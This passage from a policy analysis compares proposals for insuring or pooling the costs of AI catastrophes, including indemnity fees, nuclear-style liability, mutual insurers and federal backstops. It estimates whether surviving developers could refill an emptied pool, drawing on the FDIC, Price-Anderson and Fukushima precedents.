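Trout would spend the fees on safety research instead of saving them. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the formula Trout recommends, the government would add $12 million if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, but nothing if a single developer gave $4 million. The research may reduce the risk, but there would be no fund to pay victims. The government would pay them, and developers' later fees would rise only if the experts thought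 future disasters had become more likely. Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. For those risks, the fee works only as a tax that discourages dangerous training runs.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a companion paper on catastrophes that private insurers could still cover, Trout (2024) borrows three features from the law on nuclear accidents. Developers would be liable even if they had not been careless, victims could sue only them, and their liability would be capped. These rules would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or whether the event involved weapons or critical infrastructure.

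Developers would have to insure this liability. A premium turns a vague future loss into a definite present cost, which even an overconfident company has to take into account. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, as they do for nuclear plants, and then to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

The proposal's weak point is how much insurers could cover. Trout wants the cap to be well above what developers could pay themselves, but thinks that raising it beyond a certain level, for example $200 billion, would probably not make them more careful. That amount is more than 600 times OpenAI's reported coverage.

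### A mutual insurer

Developers could also insure one another. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. With their own money at stake, developers would enforce safety standards, review one another's incidents and share the cost of safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani think that ordinary lawsuits are too slow for this and that most end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

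Kvist, Dattani and Trout all work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which provides insurance and safety certification for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance. Kvist is its chief executive, and Dattani was on its founding team, according to Fortune (2025). Trout wrote the two 2024 papers before joining the company.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) had outlined the mutual in July. Its 37 authors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse everything in it. The report proposes a nonprofit insurer that works with conventional insurers but does not rely on them for most of its capacity. The model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual of nuclear utilities whose members must also join an industry body that inspects plants. Once, when a utility had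 ignored warnings, that body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

Developers might not form a mutual insurer voluntarily. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) therefore recommends a law requiring them to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would still bear the risk.

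A mutual works best if it has time to build up reserves. If five members each paid $1 billion a year and nothing went wrong, it would take 25 years to collect the cost of Hurricane Katrina, leaving aside interest and running costs. If a catastrophe happened sooner, most of the loss would fall on the members or the victims.

### Layers of private and public money

Two proposals divide the cost into layers. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) combines compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool, and federally backed reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, while the federal layer would cover rare, extreme ones. The pool, which is the part most like the FDIC's fund, would therefore handle the smaller losses.

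Allen's plan would make the industry pay more of the cost of a catastrophe. Each developer or its insurer would cover a first layer of losses, the industry would cover a second through payments collected after the event, and the federal government would backstop both. The plan is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which reactor operators share the cost of a large nuclear accident.

According to Allen, Trout and colleagues propose an AI version with a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. These figures are best read as rough, since they resemble the nuclear scheme's layers of about $500 million and $13 billion, and the July report calls the proportions in its AI diagram illustrative. With a $500 million first layer and a $20 billion industry pool, the government would pay $104.5 billion of a $125 billion catastrophe, or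 84 percent.

Allen wants Congress to prepare this backstop now but put it into effect only after the government has collected data on AI incidents and mapped what insurers exclude. The law would have to specify the kind of model failure it covers, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event. As a warning, Allen cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion loss from a 2017 cyberattack. They did not settle until January 2024.

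Some scholars doubt that a backstop is necessary. Allen quotes Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect an AI insurance market to develop as the one for cyberattacks did. Allen replies that in that case the backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. This reply is too simple, because even a public backstop that is never used can benefit an industry and lead it to set aside less of its own money, as the FDIC's Treasury credit line did for banks in 2009.

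Investors could take some of the risk instead. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, recommend catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The money is already in a trust when the disaster happens, so surviving developers don't have to replenish a fund, though the next bond may cost them far more. Trout and colleagues expect such bonds to play a small part because they are expensive, and note that bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of coverage for cyberattacks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies another obstacle, the lack of an agreed measure of AI losses that could trigger payment.

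### Who pays, and who refills the pool

The table compares the six designs with the FDIC's fund. It uses Friedman's article, the abstract of Stetler's paper and the July outline of the mutual.

| Design | Who pays beforehand | Who pays afterwards | What triggers payment | Who lends if cash runs out | How the pool is refilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FDIC's fund** | Banks, through premiums | Surviving banks | An insured bank fails | The Treasury, up to $100 billion | Premiums, under a plan with a target and a deadline |
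| **Shared residual liability** (Friedman) | Nobody, unless developers insure one another | The developer at fault, then its rivals | Damages exceed what that developer can pay, or another threshold | No lender named | No standing fund; the developer at fault might repay its rivals over time |
| **Government indemnity** (Trout) | Developers, through a fee per training run | The government | A disaster the program covers | The government pays directly | **Silent**; the fees go to research |
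| **Nuclear-style liability** (Trout) | Developers, through compulsory insurance | Insurers up to the cap, perhaps the government above it | A "Critical AI Occurrence" | No lender named | **Silent** |
| **Three tiers** (Stetler) | Developers, at least through compulsory insurance | Insurers, the industry pool or federally backed reinsurance | Depends on whether the loss is recurring or extreme | Not specified | Not specified |
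| **Mutual insurer** (Trout, Kvist and Dattani) | Member developers | The mutual, and so its members | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| **Staged backstop** (Allen) | Developers, through their own coverage | The industry, then the government | An official certifies an event that meets the legal definition | No lender named | **Silent** on what follows once the industry has paid |

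None of these descriptions includes a counterpart to the FDIC's restoration plan. Three of the designs partly avoid the need for one because they have no reserve to refill. Friedman's plan and Allen's second layer would collect money only after a loss, and Trout's indemnity relies on the government. But if a second catastrophe followed the first, a smaller group of the same developers would have to pay again, and it is uncertain whether developers could afford even the first payment.

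This omission matters most for a mutual or an industry pool. If its reserves run out, it has to charge its members more, pay victims less or stop offering coverage. The FDIC's choices in 2009 were controversial even though the law already set out that banks must pay, how low the reserve ratio could fall before it had to be restored, and roughly how long restoring it could take. A mutual without such rules would have to negotiate them with its members just after a catastrophe.

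The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute, asked the Treasury in May to recommend a federal reinsurance program for cyberattacks. The program would pay only once total losses reached a minimum, cap what the government pays, and recover money afterward to protect taxpayers. Allen's federal layer could use a similar rule, but Allen does not propose one.

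### Does sharing the cost encourage recklessness?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main safeguard against it is an exhaustion rule, under which rivals pay nothing until the developer at fault has paid all it can. The table below applies the rule to the earlier example, in which the damage is $100 billion and the developer can pay $40 billion. The last column shows how much the developer saves, on average, by lowering the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

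| Rule | Developer at fault pays | Rivals pay | Victims bear | Developer's saving from the safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $40 billion | 0 | $60 billion | $40 million |
| Rivals pay after exhaustion | $40 billion | $60 billion | 0 | $40 million |
| Rivals pay everything above $20 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | 0 | $20 million |

Under the exhaustion rule, the developer has as much to lose as under ordinary liability, so the pool gives it no new reason to be careless. In this respect the rule works better than deposit insurance, which lets a risky bank borrow cheaply from depositors who no longer worry about whether it will fail. Unlike depositors, most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have lent the developer money. Some might be its customers, though, and they might choose a developer less carefully if other developers guaranteed their compensation.

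Friedman would allow exceptions, because bankrupting a developer could do harm if it was close to an important safety discovery, or if a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor would hire its staff and buy its technology. The law could therefore make rivals pay above a fixed amount or above a percentage of what the developer can afford, or let an official decide when rivals pay.

These exceptions bring back much of the problem that the exhaustion rule solves. Nearly every leading developer could claim to be doing vital safety work, and an official would have to judge that claim during a crisis. The most advanced companies would have the best chance of an exception, and they may also be able to do the most damage. The government faced a similar choice in November 2008, when it rescued Citigroup because it feared the consequences of the bank's failure.

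Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the developer must repay to a collective fund, and denying the developer government grants and some legal protections. In the last row of the table, repaying $20 billion would restore the developer's original incentive. But the developer can repay the loans only if it survives and recovers. The law's best protection against moral hazard is to make the developer exhaust its own assets before its rivals pay, which may leave no company to repay the loans. Loans can therefore refill the pool mainly when the law has relaxed that requirement.

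Friedman also argues that the remaining moral hazard could be useful, because developers who fear that their rivals have become reckless will watch them more closely. Banks had a similar reason to watch one another before 2008, and it did not prevent the crisis. But one of four AI developers might owe $15 billion, which gives it a much stronger reason to pay attention than a bank that would share another's loss with thousands of others. Access is a harder problem, since companies guard their methods from competitors. The nuclear industry solved this with a separate body that inspects its members.

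Trout's 2025 article lists Friedman's plan among the alternatives to insurance and objects that these alternatives seem to be "trying to reinvent the wheel". Insurers already know how to inspect customers, charge risky ones more and refuse to pay when a customer breaks the terms. Trout accepts that insurance creates moral hazard too, and argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout thinks this is most likely when a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, covers catastrophes.

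Critics of this view point out that insurers have often underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. FDD argued in a comment to the Treasury that cyber insurance is not improving how companies protect themselves. A mutual with a monopoly would not need to underprice risks to win customers. But it would still depend on the judgment of the companies it is supposed to restrain, and they would all benefit from low premiums and lenient standards until a catastrophe occurred.

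Trout argues in the nuclear paper that a liability cap need not encourage recklessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, and that a legal cap above that limit, with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. This holds if the insurance exists and its price reflects the risk. If premiums depend only on size, a developer pays the same however careful it is.

Government backstops raise the same issue on a larger scale. After the September 11 attacks, Congress created a program that shares insurers' terrorism losses. Trout and colleagues call it a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Allen repeats the criticism and prefers the nuclear template, because the industry pays before the government does. But if the industry covered only the first $20 billion, developers as a group would have no financial reason to keep a $20 billion loss from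 growing to $100 billion, unless they also paid a fee that reflected this risk. Trout's indemnity includes such a fee, but Allen's plan does not specify one.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would instead have courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk while they still can. Trout objects that this might be unconstitutional and that courts' estimates would be erratic. The second objection also applies, to some degree, to every design here that tries to price the risk.

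### US policy in late 2026

The Trump administration wants AI developers to remain liable for the harm they cause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Less than a week later, he said in a television interview that the government would not take over responsibility from the labs. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reported this as a refusal to become their "liability shield".

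On October 9, a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It did not specify the consequences for failing to do so, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). The administration argues that existing liability law will work better than new rules.

Weil warned that nobody might be liable when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main federal law against hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Courts have also not settled how to divide responsibility between the company that built a model and the company that used it.

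This would undermine Friedman's plan in particular. Under the plan, rivals cover damages that a developer owes but cannot pay, so they would owe nothing if a court found the developer not liable. Friedman acknowledges that it needs effective liability law to work.

Two proposals in Congress would change that law. One, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The other, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care, as Trout's nuclear-style scheme would after a catastrophe. Stricter liability would give victims more valid claims without increasing what a bankrupt developer could pay.

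Some states are moving in the other direction. A 2026 Connecticut law gives AI systems some advantage in court if a licensed private organization has verified them. Under an Ohio bill, courts would presume that a verified system's developer is not liable, and a California bill would offer similar protection. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this verification model, paid for Allen's report, which recommends it. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Allen replies that the verifiers would need a public license and could not own shares in the companies they check.

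Bessent's position is compatible with Friedman's plan, which adds to the industry's liability, and with a mutual that developers finance themselves. It is harder to reconcile with Trout's indemnity or the federal layers in Allen's and Stetler's plans, because the government would bear part of the cost. A fee would reduce the subsidy, but developers would still have a public guarantee.

A government that refuses to offer a guarantee in advance might still step in after a catastrophe. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to abandon victims or let a critical industry collapse, so taxpayers already carry some of the risk without being paid for it. On this view, a formal program that charges fees could reduce the public's exposure. The argument is persuasive if the fees are high enough and the guarantee does not make developers less careful.

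No federal backstop for AI catastrophes existed when Allen's report appeared in September 2026. The terrorism program covers a cyberattack only if the government certifies it as terrorism, so it would not cover an accident at an AI developer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* concludes that a similar backstop for AI would have the greatest capacity for extreme losses but the weakest near-term political prospects, because no large AI loss has yet forced the government and insurers to agree on one.

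## Could surviving AI developers refill an emptied pool?

After an AI catastrophe, the surviving developers could probably refill a pool that owed $20 billion. They could refill one that owed $100 billion only if at least one very rich company survived with its income intact. They could not refill one that owed $1 trillion. No such analysis appears in the published proposals. The comparison and rough estimates below are original, and draw on the FDIC's record and what is known about the developers' finances in late 2026.

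### How AI developers differ from banks

Six conditions affected how easily the surviving banks could refill the FDIC's fund. AI developers compare badly on most of them.

| Condition | Banks in 2009 | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | 8,305 at the end of 2008 | A handful |
| Timing of losses | 489 failures over six years | Possibly one event |
| Survivors' cash | More than $1.3 trillion, about 28 times the prepayment | Very uneven: Anthropic has some $240 billion, while OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion this year |
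| Assets of the failed company | Loans and customers that other banks wanted | Mainly software, staff and rented computers, plus any remaining cash |
| Leaving the pool | A bank would have to give up its insured deposits | A developer could move, reorganize or lose its staff to a new company |
| Survivors' income | Profits of about $86 billion in 2010 | The same event might stop their sales |

A small pool loses much of its funding base when one member fails. The 140 bank failures of 2009 removed less than 2 percent of the fund's members. Large banks paid most of the premiums, though, so the cost was spread less widely than the number of banks suggests. In a pool of five equal developers, one failure raises each survivor's share of the cost by a quarter, and two failures raise it by two-thirds.

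The FDIC could also collect premiums and sell assets between failures, whereas an AI pool might face most of its losses at once. Allen's CSIS report warns that the failure of a single model could cause thousands of losses at otherwise unrelated companies. The pool might gain time if courts took years to settle the claims, but victims would have to wait for compensation.

A failed developer would leave less to sell than a failed bank. The FDIC recovered roughly two-thirds of the value of IndyMac's assets. According to Trout, AI startups own mostly intangible assets, such as algorithms and brands, which lose much of their value when a company defaults. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-term assets in the first half of 2026. Anthropic mostly rents its computers, though it has begun to buy some chips. A rival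 might pay for a failed developer's research, but perhaps not for the model that had caused a catastrophe.

Banks had little choice but to pay, because few could survive without insured deposits. An AI developer could avoid paying by training its models abroad, moving them to a new subsidiary, or staying below the computing-power threshold for compulsory membership. Even if the law closed these routes, employees could leave for a company that owed the pool nothing, and they would have more reason to leave as the debt grew. Trout points out that non-compete agreements are void in California, where many of them work.

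The last condition is probably the most important. Surviving banks gained customers when others failed, and surviving AI developers might too if the public blamed one careless company. But if the public blamed the technology itself, governments might restrict every developer just as the bills for refilling the pool arrived. Trout suggests that a major AI disaster could also end the investment boom that many of these companies depend on.

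AI developers are also tied to one another financially. When Anthropic went public in November, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that bought $26.0 billion of its shares in a separate private sale, according to Anthropic (2026). Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX also sell Anthropic computing capacity. If Anthropic failed, some of the companies that had to refill the pool would lose both an investment and a large customer.

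### What the developers have

Anthropic has far more cash than it did when Trout studied the industry in mid-2025. Trout thought an unexpected $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt most AI startups, but that Anthropic might survive by raising more money. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Tully put the amount at $122 billion, including short-term investments, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put it at $131 billion.

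The public offering raised another $91.6 billion before costs. Including the private sale, and leaving aside what it has earned and spent since June, Anthropic should now have about $240 billion based on Tully's figure, enough to pay $20 billion twelve times.

OpenAI's position is much weaker. The company expected to use about 80 percent more cash in 2026 than it had forecast, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

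| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss in the latest reported quarter, including stock-based pay | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Cash flow | +$3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 | −$45 billion expected in 2026, −$40 billion in 2027 |
| Future computing costs | $630 billion in contracts | $856 billion planned |
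| Valuation | $1.4 trillion on the stock market | $1.25 trillion sought in a funding round |

The figure for OpenAI's planned computing costs comes from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gave a lower third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion, which appears to leave out stock-based pay. That still exceeded the previous quarter's $10.1 billion, even though revenue had grown by about half.

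OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple in 2027, from $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $35 billion and OpenAI spent as planned, it would use up $110 billion that year instead of $40 billion. It would presumably cut its spending, but it depends on investors' confidence, which a catastrophe at a rival could destroy. OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round in early December, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

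Anthropic also needs some of its cash for existing commitments. About 70 percent of its $630 billion in computing contracts, or $441 billion, cannot be cancelled. Mowshowitz put its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Williams thought Anthropic could easily pay for its commitments if revenue kept growing exponentially, but might struggle if demand was close to its limit.

These contracts could make a bankruptcy very expensive for the pool. Suppose Anthropic caused $125 billion of damage, the cost of Hurricane Katrina. It could in principle pay all of that from its $240 billion in cash, but if it went bankrupt, its computing suppliers might claim up to $441 billion, and victims would probably have to share the cash with them in proportion to their claims. Victims would then receive about $53 billion, and the pool would owe the other $72 billion. This is close to a worst case, because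 the suppliers could reduce their losses by renting the computers to someone else. The FDIC is better protected than the pool would be, because the law puts depositors, and the FDIC when it takes their place, ahead of a failed bank's other general creditors.

Insurance would do little to reduce the pool's share. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It also warned that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reported that insurance did not even fully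 cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Trout estimated that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of liability coverage.

In 2025, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and Trout thought it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt any of them. A pool's ability to refill itself therefore depends heavily on whether these companies belong to it and whether the law lets it charge the parent company as well as the AI business.

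### What repayment would cost

Suppose the pool borrows to pay victims and the survivors repay the loan in equal yearly installments. If D is the debt, i the interest rate and T the number of years, the yearly payment is:

D × i ÷ (1 − (1 + i)^−T)

D is what the pool owes after the developer at fault has paid all it can. If D is $100 billion and the surviving developers repay it at 4 percent interest over eight years, the FDIC's normal period for a restoration plan, they would pay $14.9 billion a year. Their payments would total $119 billion, including $19 billion in interest.

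| Debt | All survivors, per year | Each of four | Each of three | Each of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $14.9 billion | $3.7 billion | $5.0 billion | $7.4 billion |
| $1 trillion | $149 billion | $37 billion | $50 billion | $74 billion |

The middle row is close to the roughly $12 billion a year that banks paid the FDIC from 2008 through 2013. But thousands of banks shared that cost, and the industry was soon making large profits. Anthropic and OpenAI together have no net income to pay from.

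If four developers survived, each would owe $3.7 billion a year toward a $100 billion debt. That is less than a tenth of the cash OpenAI expects to use up in 2026, so the payment alone would probably not ruin it. The greater danger is that investors would refuse to cover the rest of OpenAI's losses after a catastrophe. Anthropic could make the same payment from its cash for decades if it spent the cash on nothing else.

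At $1 trillion, the yearly bill of $149 billion is more than the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which was about $107 billion in the third quarter. Even if Google and Microsoft were among the four survivors, each of the four would owe $37 billion a year.

Repaying the debt would also leave the pool empty. To build a $20 billion reserve over the same eight years, the survivors would have to save another $2.2 billion a year. That would bring the total for a $100 billion debt to $17 billion a year. Until they finished, the pool would have little money for a second catastrophe.

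### Would the FDIC's tools work?

The FDIC used a special assessment, a prepayment and a long deadline, and had a Treasury credit line in reserve. Each would help an AI pool in some circumstances.

A special levy is the simplest way to cover a loss that the survivors can pay out of cash. On a $20 billion debt, four developers would owe $5 billion each. This would have little effect on Anthropic, while OpenAI would use up about 11 percent more cash that year. At $100 billion, the levy would be $25 billion each, more than the funding round that OpenAI was struggling to close. If OpenAI could not pay, the other three would owe $33 billion each, which might push the next-weakest company into default. The FDIC could exempt its weakest banks from the prepayment because they owed less than a tenth of the premiums, but exempting one member of a pool of four equal members would raise the others' shares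 by a third.

A levy might still work at $100 billion if the survivors could sell new shares. Anthropic raised $118 billion in one month, before costs. If a catastrophe at a rival cut Anthropic's market value by 80 percent, to $280 billion, it could cover its $25 billion levy by selling new shares equal to about 9 percent of that value. But it would have to find buyers when investors might be trying to leave the industry.

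Prepayment works only if members already pay large premiums, so it would not work for a pool that charges nothing until after a catastrophe. The FDIC raised $45.7 billion this way because banks were paying about $12 billion a year. If four surviving developers each owed the pool $1 billion a year, collecting three years of premiums early would raise $12 billion, which would cover 60% of a $20 billion loss but only 12% of a $100 billion one.

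Banks also had cash that was earning almost nothing, whereas developers need theirs for computing. And banks could be confident that the FDIC would still be there to provide the insurance they had paid for, while developers might doubt that a new pool would be if it had just run out of money.

A Treasury credit line could be the most useful of the four tools, because victims would receive money at once while the survivors paid over time. It would also lower the interest. A private lender might charge 8 percent after a catastrophe, which would raise the yearly payment on $100 billion over eight years from $14.9 billion to $17.4 billion. But the credit line would have to exist before the catastrophe, as the FDIC's did before its losses, or the pool would have to wait for Congress.

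The Treasury could lend to the FDIC only if assessments were expected to repay the loan. A similar rule for AI would require a forecast of the developers' income, and OpenAI's large error about its own cash needs in 2026 suggests that such a forecast would be unreliable. The credit line would work for a debt of $20 billion, and perhaps for $100 billion if rich companies backed it. At $1 trillion, much of the loan would in practice be a government grant.

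A long deadline may help AI developers more than it helped banks, because AI revenue is growing much faster. OpenAI's $3.7 billion share would be about 11 percent of its expected 2026 revenue, but only 3.5 percent of its 2027 forecast. Spreading the $100 billion over 20 years instead of eight would halve the yearly payment to $7.4 billion but raise total interest from $19 billion to $47 billion.

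This advantage disappears if the catastrophe ends the growth. A longer deadline also leaves more time for a second disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 2 percent a year, the chance of at least one is 15 percent over eight years and 33 percent over 20. New companies could undercut the survivors if they were exempt from repaying the old debt, but requiring them to contribute would make them pay for a disaster that happened before they existed.

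### US nuclear operators

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the model for Allen's plan, each US nuclear site carries $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator owes a further payment called a retrospective premium. Since October 2023, Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules have capped this premium at $158 million per reactor for each accident, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge, and at $24.7 million per reactor in any one year.

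Premiums from about 95 reactors would total $15 billion, but the commission could collect no more than $2.3 billion a year, so collecting all of it would take until the seventh year. (The older figure of about $13 billion predates the latest inflation adjustment.) If claims came in faster than premiums, the commission could ask Congress for money or, with congressional approval, borrow from the Treasury. Later premiums would be used to repay the advance with interest. The law thus has something like the FDIC's credit line and restoration plan, although Congress would still have to approve the extra money.

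Nobody knows how well retrospective premiums would work, because nuclear operators have never had to pay one. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the first layer of insurance was enough to cover the claims and legal costs, which came to about $71 million.

The yearly limit is still useful because it protects the survivors from ruin. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time and sells its electricity for $40 per megawatt-hour has revenue of about $315 million a year, and the maximum premium would take about 8 percent of that. The following estimates apply the same 8 percent to AI developers and solve the repayment formula for the largest debt they could repay in eight years at 4 percent interest.

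| Survivors | Revenue stays at its third-quarter pace | Revenue falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $58 billion | $29 billion |
| Anthropic alone | $36 billion | $18 billion |
| OpenAI alone | $22 billion | $11 billion |
| A technology company with $300 billion of yearly revenue | $162 billion | $81 billion |

These estimates are generous for OpenAI, which would have to raise the 8 percent from investors or lenders while losing money. As the last row shows, one large technology company could carry more debt than Anthropic and OpenAI combined, but only if the pool charged it on all its revenue. Friedman's suggested formula counts only revenue from AI products, which would leave out most of Google's advertising revenue. Charging a company on its other revenue would make the pool much stronger, but would also give the company a reason to sell its AI business or move it into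 a separate company.

Reactor operators are easier to hold to such an arrangement than AI developers because they cannot move a power plant abroad or run it without a license. The limit also means that in a $125 billion catastrophe, the nuclear pool and the first layer of insurance together would cover about 12 percent of victims' losses.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan made surviving companies help pay for another company's disaster. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), owed far more than it could pay. Japanese law put no limit on its liability, and its insurance for the site covered only 120 billion yen.

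In August 2011, Japan's parliament passed a law creating a public body to finance the compensation. The government gives this body special bonds, and the body cashes them as TEPCO needs money. TEPCO and the country's other nuclear companies repay the government through yearly contributions, and TEPCO pays extra when its profits allow. In 2012 the government took control of TEPCO in return for 1 trillion yen of new capital.

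The limit on this support rose from 5 trillion yen to 9 trillion, then 13.5 trillion and, in December 2023, 15.4 trillion (about $100 billion at 150 yen to the dollar). Like the FDIC in 2008 and 2009, the Japanese government repeatedly underestimated the cost.

Repayment has been very slow. By 2022, TEPCO had received about 10 trillion yen. For most of the preceding decade, the companies' ordinary contributions came to 163 billion yen a year, about a third of it from TEPCO. That rate yields 1.6 trillion yen over ten years, and TEPCO's additional payments added roughly half a trillion. On these figures, the companies had repaid about a fifth of the money. Japan's Board of Audit estimated in 2022 that repayment could last into the 2060s.

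Even this was possible only because the government paid the interest. The ordinary contributions came to 1.6 percent of the 10 trillion yen a year. At any interest rate above that, they would not have covered the interest, and the debt would have grown without TEPCO's extra payments. To repay the debt over eight years at 4 percent interest, the companies would have had to pay about 1.5 trillion yen a year, nine times what they paid.

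The accident also hurt the surviving utilities' income. From September 2013 to August 2015, none of Japan's reactors was running, and the utilities had to buy expensive fuel to replace the lost power. They could still contribute because they had other power plants and could pass much of the cost on to customers. Since 2020, Japan has collected part of the money through charges for using the electricity grid, which even customers of companies without reactors pay.

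AI developers have no such captive customers. A developer that raised its prices to pay for a rival's catastrophe would lose business to companies outside the pool, unless the government taxed all AI use. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft resemble the Japanese utilities in having other sources of income, which they could rely on if governments restricted AI.

The Japanese arrangement got money to victims and kept TEPCO running so that the company could contribute from future profits. It is good evidence that a government can advance a very large sum and recover some of it from an industry with few members, but it gives little reason to think such an industry could repay $100 billion on the FDIC's timetable.

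### A pool for smaller disasters

A pool can be worth having even if it can't cover the worst case. Disasters costing $5 billion or $20 billion may be more likely than one costing $1 trillion, and surviving developers could refill a pool after those. A $20 billion pool would also provide much more insurance than most developers have now. Four developers each contributing $1 billion a year could build it in about five years, ignoring interest. If a $20 billion disaster came sooner, a levy of $5 billion on each developer would cover it.

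Members would also have a reason to watch one another, as under Friedman's plan. Friedman suggests that they could form a tiered mutual insurer, much as large US law firms have formed mutuals for professional liability. Members that met minimum safety standards would get basic coverage, and those that did more could buy more coverage. Trout's work offers some support for starting with smaller disasters. Precautions against them should also reduce the risk of human extinction, to the extent that they share causes.

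How closely developers would watch one another depends partly on how much they expect to lose. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a rival causes a disaster and leaves the pool owing $100 billion. If four surviving developers split the bill equally, the expected cost to each is $25 million a year, which Anthropic earns in just over three hours. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $250 million a year, enough to pay for a serious inspection program. A weaker company would have more reason to watch its rivals than these averages suggest, because a single $25 billion bill could ruin it.

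Trout doubts that money matters this much to the people in charge. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Both believe they are in a race that may decide humanity's future. This is only an intuition, but it is plausible, and it weakens the case for relying on financial incentives alone. Inspections that developers must pass to keep their coverage might have more effect, if developers cannot operate without coverage.

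If the pool covers only smaller disasters, members would have good reason to prevent accidents in general, but no additional financial reason to prevent the largest. With each member's liability capped at $5 billion, a rival's worst disaster would cost a member no more than a $20 billion disaster split evenly among four members. A risk-based fee, as in Trout's indemnity plan, could correct this if anyone could estimate the risk.

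Better estimates would also help in setting the pool's size. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government have insurers estimate the cost of severe AI disasters, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. These estimates could show which disasters a $20 billion pool would cover and how much of the cost would be left to victims or the government, though not how likely the disasters are.

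The law creating the pool would have to settle who pays that remainder. US nuclear law leaves the decision to Congress after an accident. Japan took five months to pass its law, while people who had fled their homes waited for compensation.
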